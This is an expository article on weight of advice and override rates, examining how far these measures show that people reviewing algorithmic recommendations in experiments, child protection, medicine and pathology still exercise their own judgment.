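# Weight of advice and override rates as evidence of retained human judgment

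## How people receive advice from algorithms, and what gets recorded

Weight of advice and override rate both measure how people use recommendations from algorithms. Weight of advice (WOA) is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has a WOA of 0.5. Override rate is the share of an algorithm's outputs that a person rejects or changes, so a doctor who dismisses 30 of 100 drug warnings has an override rate of 30 percent. Psychologists use WOA mostly in experiments, while override rates come mostly from workplaces, where software records what staff did with each recommendation.

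Psychologists devised weight of advice to study how people use advice, and software designers log overrides largely to find out whether their alerts are useful. Neither group set out to measure whether a person is still judging the case, but people also read these figures as signs of who is deciding, and some regulators treat override logs that way. On this reading, an official who sometimes rejects the algorithm's output seems to be in charge, while one who never does seems to approve whatever it produces. There is serious reason to worry about whether officials are in control. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

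The question here is what the two figures show about human control, which is separate from accuracy. Someone who copies an excellent algorithm without looking at the cases will usually be right, and may be right more often than someone who thinks hard about every case.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the research on advice uses a procedure called the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. The judge is the person who makes the decision, and the advisor is the person or algorithm that offers an estimate or recommendation. The judge first writes down an estimate, then sees the advisor's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a second estimate, which may repeat the first, match the advice or differ from both.

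In *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024) cite a study from 2000 as typical. Undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. They then received another estimate for each question, whether they wanted it or not, and answered again. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60), plus one shekel for each estimate that was more accurate than average. They could not talk to the advisor.

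The procedure can stay the same when an algorithm replaces the human advisor. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the person's actual weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, while others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. Everyone then guessed again. Because the advice was identical, the researchers could attribute a difference between the two groups' revisions to the label.

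Suppose a participant guesses 150 pounds, sees advice of 163, and gives a final answer of 160. The first guess records the participant's independent judgment, meaning what a person decides, or would have decided, about a case without seeing the advice. It shows a researcher that the participant started 13 pounds away from the advice and moved 10 pounds toward it. Without the first guess, the researcher couldn't distinguish this participant from someone who thought 160 all along.

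The procedure also works for yes-or-no decisions, which are common in practice. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, identified the features the AI had highlighted (to check that they had read the explanation), and predicted again. A binary answer can't move partway toward the advice, so researchers can instead measure the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to the algorithm's.

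The same three steps occur on the Norwegian game show *Alle mot 1*. Contestants estimate things like how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. They can then ask for advice from family or friends, celebrities, or the average viewer in their hometown, and revise their answer. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied five seasons, in which contestants made 382 judgments but received advice on only 147, since they could use each source just once per episode. Weight of advice cannot be calculated for the other 235 judgments, and the same gap occurs wherever consulting the advisor is optional.

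### Advice at work

Workplace software rarely has users enter their own judgment before it displays the advice, partly because the extra step takes time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk tool when deciding whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. The tool uses administrative records on the children and adults involved to calculate a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees the score, has access to the family's history and what the caller said, and then decides whether to "screen in" the case. If the score for a child's risk of removal from the home is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the case out. The worker never enters a decision reached without the score.

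A risk score is also not quite a recommendation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial at another US child protection agency, where teams of about five workers could look up a score from 1 to 20 while they discussed a case. The teams kept full discretion over which families to investigate. It is fairly clear what accepting a 19 means, but not what accepting an 11 would mean. To calculate an override rate from such records, an analyst would first have to choose a cut-off above which the score counts as advice to investigate, and the rate would depend on that choice. Consulting the tool was also voluntary, so there was nothing to override when nobody looked at the score. The teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

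Hospital software often records responses to advice more explicitly. *CDS Hooks*, a standard published by the health-data standards organisation HL7, describes how to connect advice software to patient records. Advice appears on the clinician's screen as a "card". The clinician can accept a suggestion on the card, dismiss the card or ignore it. The feedback record identifies the card, the time of the action and the outcome, either "accepted" or "overridden". It can also include a reason for an override; the standard's examples include "Patient refused" and "Contraindicated". The advice service receives no report when a clinician ignores a card, so an override rate calculated from this feedback excludes ignored cards.

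HL7 says the feedback is meant to help the service improve, and two possible outcomes may be enough for that. If doctors dismiss a warning 95 percent of the time, somebody should probably review it, whatever the doctors were thinking.

Some hospital advice arrives after the clinician has already drafted an order, such as a prescription, because signing the order is one of the standard's trigger points. The request for advice can include the draft, which is a kind of first judgment. But the feedback record has no field for the draft, so an analyst who wants to compare it with the final order has to match separate records.

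Logs like these provide two rates. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the algorithm's output, whatever the reason, and the override rate is the share of outputs that people reject or change. When people must either follow an output or override it, the two rates add up to 100 percent. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 percent of trials and followed it in the other 69.5 percent.

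The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which overrides were mistakes. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent, so their overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they removed them. This is fairly strong evidence that the overrides hurt accuracy, but much weaker evidence about whether participants were using their own judgment, because a person who rejects correct advice may have studied the case closely and got it wrong.

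### Sequential and concurrent presentation

In a judge-advisor experiment, the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise the answer. Researchers call this order sequential presentation. In concurrent presentation, the person sees the advice together with the case and answers once.

Only sequential presentation yields a recorded independent judgment. Under concurrent presentation, the person may form their own view, but it goes unrecorded, and the advice may have shaped it from the start. An answer that matches the advice could come from someone who would have given it anyway or from someone the advice persuaded. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, raise the same objection to measures that treat reliance as simply accepting or rejecting an output. Other researchers, they note, use switch fraction or weight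 of advice instead, and both measures require an answer given before the advice.

Experimenters mostly collect a first answer before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used sequential presentation, in which people answer before seeing the advice, and four used concurrent presentation, in which the advice appears with the question. Some used both. These numbers probably overstate how common the sequential order is in research generally, because the review left out papers that measured only outcomes like accuracy or agreement, which researchers can calculate without a first answer.

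Twenty of the 22 papers also relied on novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers. The best records of independent judgment tend to come from people doing unfamiliar tasks for a researcher. Control over decisions matters most for caseworkers and doctors, but their records often contain no independent judgment.

Conversations with chatbots fit neither arrangement well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user asks, refines the question and asks again, and that the system's influence on framing and wording builds up over many turns. This makes it hard to say which moment counts as "before the advice".

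### Three terms for how people respond

Three terms are common in this research. De-Arteaga and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation after failing to notice or consider available information that would indicate it is wrong. Algorithm aversion, named by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) in *Algorithm Aversion*, is people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. They found this tendency especially strong after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues use the term algorithm appreciation for their finding that people give more weight to the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

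The experiments behind algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation measured different things, so the two terms don't mark positions on a single scale from too little trust to too much. In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants forecast how well business school applicants would do. Some of them first saw how a statistical model, their own forecasts or both had performed on 15 applicants. Each participant then chose, once, whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten rounds. The study therefore recorded a choice between forecasters, made in advance, rather than a response to advice about a particular case. Logg and colleagues object that later writers cite the work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, even though participants who had not seen any forecasts beforehand chose the model more often than they chose a human.

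An override rate does not establish algorithm aversion when it is high or automation bias when it is low. By definition, automation bias requires that the person failed to take in contrary information, and a list of accepted recommendations does not show whether there was any such information.

### One log entry, two histories

Suppose a teacher calls a child protection hotline about a nine-year-old. The caseworker's software displays a risk score of 17 out of 20 and recommends an investigation. The caseworker clicks to confirm, and the system logs the recommendation as "accepted".

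In one history, the caseworker started with the teacher's account, in which the boy said his mother had been away for two nights. The file also included an earlier call from a neighbour with a similar story. The caseworker decided to send an investigator before looking at the score, and would have sent one even if the score had been 4.

In the other scenario, thirty calls were waiting. The caseworker saw the score of 17 and accepted the recommendation without opening the teacher's account or the file. If the score had been 4, with a recommendation to close the case, the caseworker would have closed it.

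The child, the score, the decision and the log entry are the same in both histories. Sending an investigator may well have been right both times. A timestamp would not show which history occurred, because it records when the caseworker clicked but not what the caseworker had read by then. If the supervisor finds a 95 percent agreement rate in a month of such entries, either way of working could have produced it.

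## What it means for a person to retain judgment

If the score had stayed at 17 but the teacher had also mentioned that the boy's grandmother was staying with him, the caseworker who read the account might well have closed the case. The one who never opened it would still have sent an investigator.

A person retains judgment when the final decision still depends on their own assessment of the case, so that a different assessment would have led to a different decision even if the advice were the same. A person can lean heavily on advice and still retain judgment in this sense. For example, someone who moves halfway toward advice of 200 will answer 150 if their first guess was 100, but 160 if it was 120.

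This definition depends on what would have happened, which nobody can observe directly and which a record of what did happen cannot settle. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a caseworker's run of sensible decisions does not show what those decisions depended on.

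Dependence also comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which requires "moderate" responsiveness to reasons. This means that the process that leads a person to act must be able to respond to strong reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A reviewer who would reject a recommendation only if it named the wrong child retains a little judgment, but much less than one who would reject it after noticing a weak point in the evidence. There is probably no natural line between them, so a claim that someone "retains judgment" is incomplete unless it specifies what sort of difference in the case would have changed the decision.

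### Control and accuracy

Suppose an algorithm gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A diligent reviewer reads every file and overrides 20 of the outputs. Four overrides correct a mistake and 16 replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the final score is 78. A second reviewer copies all 100 outputs without opening a file and scores 90, but only the first reviewer has retained judgment.

People can also use their control for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. They argue that the attack is under meaningful human control and that the commander is culpable for it.

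People who study oversight often use a different standard. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, the diligent reviewer is a bad overseer, and the agency would do better without one. This seems a good standard for a safety measure, but an agency could use it to learn whether its reviewers are helping and still not know whether they are exercising judgment.

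People may have reasons to want human judgment even when it lowers accuracy. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and describes two hopes behind requiring human oversight. One is quality control, in which a person catches the algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do this reliably. The other is that officials will respond to the circumstances of the individual in front of them, which an algorithm with fixed decision rules cannot do in a new or marginal case. Evidence about accuracy is mostly relevant to quality control. Responding to the individual requires retained judgment, though someone with an unusual case presumably also wants the official to be competent.

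### The argument from never overriding

People who treat a very low override rate as a sign of lost control seem to rely on an argument like this:

1. Retained judgment requires that the decision depend on the person's assessment.
2. Anyone whose assessment counts will sometimes reject the advice.
3. So a person who never overrides has not retained judgment.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 just restates the definition, but premise 2 is false. Suppose a pharmacist checks 60 prescriptions in a day against software that recommends a dose for each. The pharmacist works out every dose, and all 60 match because the patients are ordinary and the doses are standard, so there is nothing to reject. If a recommendation had looked wrong, the pharmacist would have changed it. Dependence is about what the pharmacist would have done in that case, but premise 2 assumes that such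 a case will occur.

A much more plausible version of premise 2 is that anyone whose assessment counts will reject the advice in at least some of the cases where the two conflict. The conclusion then needs an extra premise, that such conflicts occurred, which a log without overrides cannot confirm. A record of accepting every recommendation is therefore only probabilistic evidence that the person's assessment does not count, and it is stronger the more often a person judging alone would have disagreed. The evidence is weak for 60 standard prescriptions but would be strong for ten thousand contested asylum claims.

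### Four reviewers

An experienced radiologist reads an X-ray, sees a fracture, and then finds that the software has flagged the same fracture. This is concurrence, or agreement that the person's own assessment supports. The radiologist has normally retained judgment too, because they would have reported an intact bone as intact whatever the software displayed.

Agreeing with the algorithm doesn't guarantee retained judgment, though. A junior colleague might read each X-ray carefully but sign off the software's answer whenever they disagree with it. If both find a fracture, the report lists one, but it would have listed one even if the colleague had seen none. The colleague's assessment made no difference to the decision. So even proof that someone formed an independent view and agreed with the algorithm would not settle whether they were in control.

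A clerk who approves every recommendation unread is what people usually call a "human in the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define human involvement as constitutive when the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, and they compare such a person to a gate. The clerk's involvement is constitutive in this sense because no decision goes out without the clerk's approval. But the clerk affects only whether a decision goes out, while the algorithm determines what it is. Baum and Laux therefore deny that someone who must click "approve" each time, but does so without genuine judgment, counts as an overseer.

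Another reviewer, worried that a record of pure approvals will look bad, rolls a die for each case and rejects the recommendation on a six. The override rate settles near 17 percent, which might well reassure an auditor. Yet nothing about the cases affects the decisions, so the reviewer has retained no more judgment than the clerk. The reviewer is still responsible for the decisions. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome. Few officials roll dice, but a tired one who rejects recommendations erratically could produce much the same log.

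The supervisor's position is different because the system issues decisions by itself. The supervisor watches and can stop any of them, but in a whole year stops none. Baum and Laux call this kind of involvement corrective, meaning that the process runs to completion by default unless the person steps in to prevent, change or override the result. They compare the corrective role to a switch. The line between gate and switch falls between two neighbouring steps on an influential scale of automation. On the lower step the computer acts only if the human approves, and on the higher one it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

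An hour without overrides looks the same in the log whether the supervisor was reviewing decisions or at lunch. But a supervisor who examined the decisions and would have stopped a bad one did retain judgment. Baum and Laux say that watching without intervening has no causal effect on the particular output, but does change what would have happened to a defective one. A sincere intention to step in is not enough. Gaube and colleagues note that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize when action is needed and the power to carry it out. A supervisor who could not have recognized a bad decision therefore did not retain judgment, even if they were present.

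A caseworker who has to approve each of a tool's recommendations may also be responsible for noticing when the tool has started to go wrong. Baum and Laux think these two roles are in tension, because taking part in a process can make a person lose the critical distance needed to oversee it.

### Choosing to follow the algorithm

A harder case is a doctor who compares an algorithm's dosing recommendations with their own and with patients' outcomes over two years, and finds that the algorithm did clearly better. The doctor decides to follow it from then on without working out each dose. This counts as deference, which means following advice without reassessing the case, on the reasoned view that the source is more reliable. Surrendered judgment means accepting advice without assessing either the case or the source.

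By the definition above, the doctor has not retained judgment over individual doses, because each dose would have been the same whatever the doctor would have thought about the patient. Even before algorithms were involved, philosophers disagreed about whether someone in the doctor's position has lost control or used it.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains his answer, someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directive then pre-empts your own reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. Raz was mainly concerned with governments, but Moore, in *Requiem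 for a Concept*, lists deference to an expert's advice among the things Raz thought the idea could explain.

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) extends the account to belief. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, I should let its view replace my other reasons. Even a GPS can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski treats this deference as part of self-government: "Believing on authority is a demand of conscientious self-governance." On this view, the doctor exercised judgment in deciding which source to trust.

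Zagzebski's account implies what Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book she is defending, calls content-independence: if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. The doctor would likewise have given twice the dose if the algorithm had recommended it. So Zagzebski and someone who accuses the doctor of no longer judging could agree completely about what the doctor does but disagree about whether it is a failing.

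The main argument for deferring is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons back in risks lowering your accuracy. Lange (2025) sets out this argument in *Epistemic Deference to AI* before criticizing it. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 75 percent. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and per 100 cases the algorithm must be right in 15 more disagreements than the doctor. A doctor who sides with their own view in a random half of the disagreements is therefore 7.5 percentage points less accurate than one who always defers. Overriding improves accuracy only if the doctor can pick out disagreements in which they are right more than half the time.

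Whether people can do this is an empirical question, and several objections to deference imply that they sometimes can. Lange stresses that an authority may not have considered everything a non-expert knows, and that users of a successful AI system may wrongly assume it has. For example, a caseworker who heard fear in a caller's voice has a reason the risk score could not include. A related objection is that pre-emption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls Zagzebski's position "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Lange thinks this problem is worse with opaque AI, because a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has no medical reasons left.

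Other critics reject deference even when it works. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that a rational person has an inviolable duty to act on their own moral assessment in each instance, which rules out obedience altogether. One reply is that a person can autonomously choose to suspend their own decision-making sometimes. Raz himself partly supported Wolff by allowing an exception for cases where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. In the encyclopedia's example, a team of government psychologists could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose, but it would still be better for him to choose. If some public decisions are like this, say because a defendant is owed a judge's own view, a good track record would not be enough to justify deferring.

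Hurd and others argue that it cannot be rational to ignore the particular facts of a case. Deciding when to break a rule also seems to require the deliberation that the rule was meant to avoid. Raz's main response was that people should depart from the rule only in clear cases, which they can spot without deliberating every time. A dose ten times the normal one would presumably be a clear case. But the doctor would still have to look at the patient and the dose closely enough to notice, so the decision would depend on the doctor's assessment, if only in extreme cases.

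Lange's own proposal leaves the user more room for judgment. The user should treat the AI's output as one weighty reason among others and defer by default, but should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons the system plausibly did not consider. In a routine case, someone following Lange's rule and someone following Zagzebski's would behave identically, but Lange's user has to keep checking for exceptions and would act on one.

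Considered deference seems best understood as control over the policy of following an algorithm, but not over individual cases. A person keeps that control only as long as they would notice if the algorithm's record got worse and would then stop following it. A doctor who checked the record once, two software updates ago, and not since is moving toward surrender. Deference to a well-monitored algorithm may be the best arrangement available for patients who mainly want the right dose, but it offers much less to someone who wanted an official to consider their particular circumstances.

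### Meaningful human control

Deference also spreads responsibility to whoever built, tested or approved the system. The idea of meaningful human control covers this wider group. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats wanted a stronger principle than having a person somewhere in the process. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be present and still lack the information, options or psychological capacity to respond properly. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

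Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. This resembles the dependence in retained judgment, except that the reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. A benefits system that faithfully applies rules written by a parliament could satisfy tracking even if the clerk who approves its outputs exercises no judgment.

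Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone intending harm. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its effects. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. An individual reviewer could retain judgment in every case and still work in an organization with this gap. Overrides are evidence about that reviewer's part in the decisions, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the organization.

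Fischer and Ravizza add that the process behind a person's action must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. Long use of an algorithm can raise a much milder form of the same problem. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of which patients are in danger has been reshaped by its predictions. When the clinician overrides an alert, the decision depends on the clinician's assessment, so this is retained judgment by the definition above. But that assessment now partly reflects how the system estimates risk. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgment by independent means, and they accept that the answer is often a matter of degree. If the system tends to miss one kind of deterioration, the clinician may have learned to miss it too, and would then have no reason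 to override.

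## How weight of advice is calculated and where the number misleads

A decision can depend on a person's own assessment a lot or a little, and for numerical estimates weight of advice looks like a way to measure how much. The formula is:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first answers 150, sees advice of 163 and settles on 155. That person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. Keeping 150 would give 0, and switching to 163 would give 1. A final answer of 145 would move away from the advice and give −0.38, while 170 would overshoot it and give 1.54.

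Rearranging the formula turns the final answer into a weighted average:

final estimate = WOA × advice + (1 − WOA) × first estimate

The remaining 62 percent can be read as the person's own share of the decision only if they would have given the advice the same weight from a different starting point, which a single revision can't show. Had they started at 140, they might have found 163 implausibly high and ignored it, or concluded that they knew too little and copied it.

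*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a 2018 study of how people use predictive models, includes WOA because the measure distinguishes a large move toward the advice from a first estimate that was already close. If the advice is 163 and the final answer is 160, WOA is 0.95 for a person who started at 100 and 0 for a person who started at 160.

### When the first estimate is at or near the advice

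If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and WOA is undefined. The pharmacist whose 60 doses all matched the software's would have no WOA. The clearest cases of concurrence therefore drop out of the data, which can badly distort the average. Suppose a reviewer independently reaches the algorithm's answer in 90 of 100 cases and adopts its answer in the other ten. The mean WOA is 1, which looks like complete dependence, but it is based on only those ten cases.

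The number of cases that drop out depends on the scale. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They used a variant of WOA that is undefined only when the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate are all identical. Their analysis of it covered 549 of the 560 assisted estimates, and losing 11 hardly matters. The loss would probably be much larger if people were choosing among five severity grades or a few standard doses.

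Some experiments rule out exact agreement between participants and advice in advance, which is sensible for studying persuasion. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, had a computer generate "advice" by raising or lowering each participant's first estimate by a set percentage. In one experiment they also made sure that the advice differed from that estimate by at least two calories, so that participants could always move toward it.

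WOA can also mislead when the advice is close to the initial estimate. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 101 and ends at 103 has a WOA of 3. If the advice had been 160, the same three-unit move would have given a WOA of 0.05. The person who answered 103 more likely reconsidered the question than followed the advice, even though a WOA of 3 looks like extreme influence.

Researchers often truncate WOA values outside the range of 0 to 1, setting those above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0, or remove them. Schultze and colleagues truncated, noting that such values usually make up less than 5 percent of cases. Even a few can still change the mean. If nine revisions have a WOA of 0.3 and a tenth has a WOA of 3, the mean is 0.57 with raw values, 0.37 after truncation and 0.30 after removal.

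Truncation also discards evidence about judgment. A person who starts at 100, sees advice of 120 and moves down to 90 has a WOA of −0.5. Truncation changes this to 0, the same score as someone who never looked at the advice, even though the person may have read it, distrusted it and re-examined the case.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that avoids out-of-range values by ignoring the direction of the change. It divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. They acknowledge that the result can be ambiguous. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 130, a final answer of 110 scores 0.33, and so does a final answer of 70. If the advice is identical to the first estimate and the person changes their answer anyway, the score is 0.5 regardless of the size or direction of the change.

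### Averaging and choosing

Suppose 100 people each estimate 100 and then see advice of 200. If all of them change their answer to 150, the mean weight of advice is 0.5. If 50 switch to 200 and 50 stay at 100, the mean is also 0.5. Everyone in the first group combined their own estimate with the advice, whereas half of the second group gave the advisor's answer unchanged.

Himmelstein and Budescu credit earlier researchers with noticing that WOA typically has three peaks: one at 0, where people keep their first estimate, one at 1, where they adopt the advice, and one in between, where they compromise. Mean WOA is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, and a mean this low may largely reflect how many people didn't move at all. If 50 percent keep their first estimate, 10 percent adopt the advice and 40 percent compromise with a weight of 0.4, the mean is 0.26. This complicates the well-known conclusion,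 which psychologists have drawn from these low means, that people weigh their own opinions more heavily than advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, explain that tendency by the fact that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's.

Himmelstein and Budescu use a dual-hurdle model, which splits advice-taking into two stages. The first stage estimates the probability that a person declines the advice (WOA = 0), adopts it (WOA = 1) or compromises. The second estimates where between 0 and 1 the weight falls for people who compromise. A factor such as the advisor's reputation can affect each stage separately, so the model can distinguish advice that more people copy from advice that moves compromisers further. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues, they traced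 algorithm appreciation to the first stage.

In the two-stage model, the first stage is a low-effort choice and the second is high-effort averaging. That is plausible as psychology, but the model sorts people by their answers without measuring effort. Someone could study a photograph for five minutes, decide that the advised figure of 163 is right after all, and type 163. Someone else could answer halfway between 163 and their own first estimate without thinking. The model would classify the first person as an adopter and the second as a compromiser, though the adopter did far more to assess the case. Rounding can also cause misclassification, since a person who means to accept 163 but types 160 counts as a compromiser.

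*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues in 2026, applied the dual-hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common strategy, and participants adopted advice outright relatively rarely. But the mix varied greatly between studies and between people, and in some studies participants declined advice more often than they compromised. A mean WOA from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how people use advice in another, even if both settings have the same mean.

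### The distance of the advice

WOA also depends on how far the advice is from the first estimate. Earlier research, including Yaniv's, suggested that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. Schultze and colleagues suspected that this work had missed what happens when advice is very close to the first estimate, because it grouped distances into broad categories.

In the first of six experiments, 27 students made 60 estimates of the distance between two European capitals. They believed that the advice came from a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task, but a computer had generated it by changing their own answer by between 5 and 75 percent. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, the students kept that estimate in about 80 percent of cases. The average weight of advice rose steeply as the advice moved further away, then slowly declined.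 In the pooled data from all six experiments, it peaked when the advice differed from the first estimate by about 64 percent. The rise before the peak was consistent across experiments, but the fall after it was much weaker and was not statistically significant in the pooled data.

Schultze and colleagues think that people treat advice very close to their own answer as practically the same and see no reason to adjust. Confidence ratings support this, since students became more confident after seeing near advice even though they hardly changed their answers. So a WOA of 0 can come from someone who took the advice as confirmation, which is closer to agreeing with it than resisting it.

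A lower WOA can accompany a larger change in someone's estimate. In all six experiments, people on average moved further in absolute terms as the advice became more distant from their first estimate. Suppose someone first estimates 1,000 kilometres. Advice of 1,600 kilometres with a WOA of 0.4 moves the estimate by 240 kilometres, while advice of 2,400 kilometres with a WOA of 0.3 moves it by 420.

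Comparing WOA between groups is risky when their initial estimates lie at different distances from the advice. Experienced staff may start closer to a good algorithm than novices do, and so leave more of their estimates unchanged. Their mean WOA could then be lower even if they would respond to a distant recommendation as novices would. An analyst would need to compare the groups at similar distances before concluding that the experienced staff were more independent.

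### Regression instead of ratios

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue that formulas of this kind cause several measurement problems, and propose estimating the weights by regression. In the simplest version, the analyst uses many cases to find the weights on the first estimate and the advice that best predict the final estimate. This avoids dividing by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, so one case where they nearly agree can't produce a value of 3. The weight on advice can also vary from case to case. In a model that Rebholz (2023) applied to algorithmic advice, it is the sum of a general weight, adjustments for each person and each question, and the effects of things like the advice's source.

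Rosbach and colleagues ran a regression on all 560 of their assisted estimates and found a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. With a ten-second countdown on the screen, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Cases in which the expert and the AI started with the same number can stay in such an analysis, but they don't show how the expert divides the weight, because every weighted average of two equal numbers is that same number.

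A weight of nearly half may also overstate how much the advice changed decisions. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent tumour cells, the threshold for a form of DNA sequencing. The experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 cases. A pathologist who moves from 60 percent to 50 after seeing an AI estimate of 40 has a WOA of 0.5, but the sample is suitable for sequencing either way.

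A more serious problem is that the pathologists and the AI looked at the same images. Rosbach and colleagues note that regression weights are hard to interpret when the judge and the advisor share information. The two-week gap makes this worse, because people seldom give exactly the same estimate twice. If a pathologist's first estimate was too low, a fresh look would probably produce a higher one, and the AI's estimate would probably be higher too. The regression would then give the AI some weight even if the pathologist had ignored it. It is unclear how much of the 0.44 arose this way, because every participant had the AI's help the second time.

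Random assignment deals with this. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 products. Each employee then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, assigned at random, and could revise their choice. The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups' averages differed by about 0.37, so roughly 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's choices. Because the portfolios were assigned at random, participants' prior views are unlikely to explain the gap. The method also doesn't require excluding people who already agreed with the advice.

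The 37 percent still averages different kinds of behaviour. About 19 percent of participants changed nothing. Among those who revised, 95 percent moved in the recommended direction, and they made about half of the suggested adjustment. Regression weights also average these behaviours together unless the analyst separately models the choice to decline or adopt the advice.

Regression can also handle more than one advisor, which the simple ratio cannot. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants played a forecasting game and in some rounds saw recommendations from both a workplace AI and a personal AI. The rule fitted to those rounds gave about a third of the weight to the person's initial forecast.

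### The weight that makes estimates most accurate

Even a perfectly measured WOA would be hard to interpret, because someone trying to be accurate should sometimes weight advice heavily. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze compare weighting with two simpler strategies, averaging the two estimates and choosing the better one. The best weight is easy to derive if the person and the advisor make independent errors and neither tends to estimate too high or too low.

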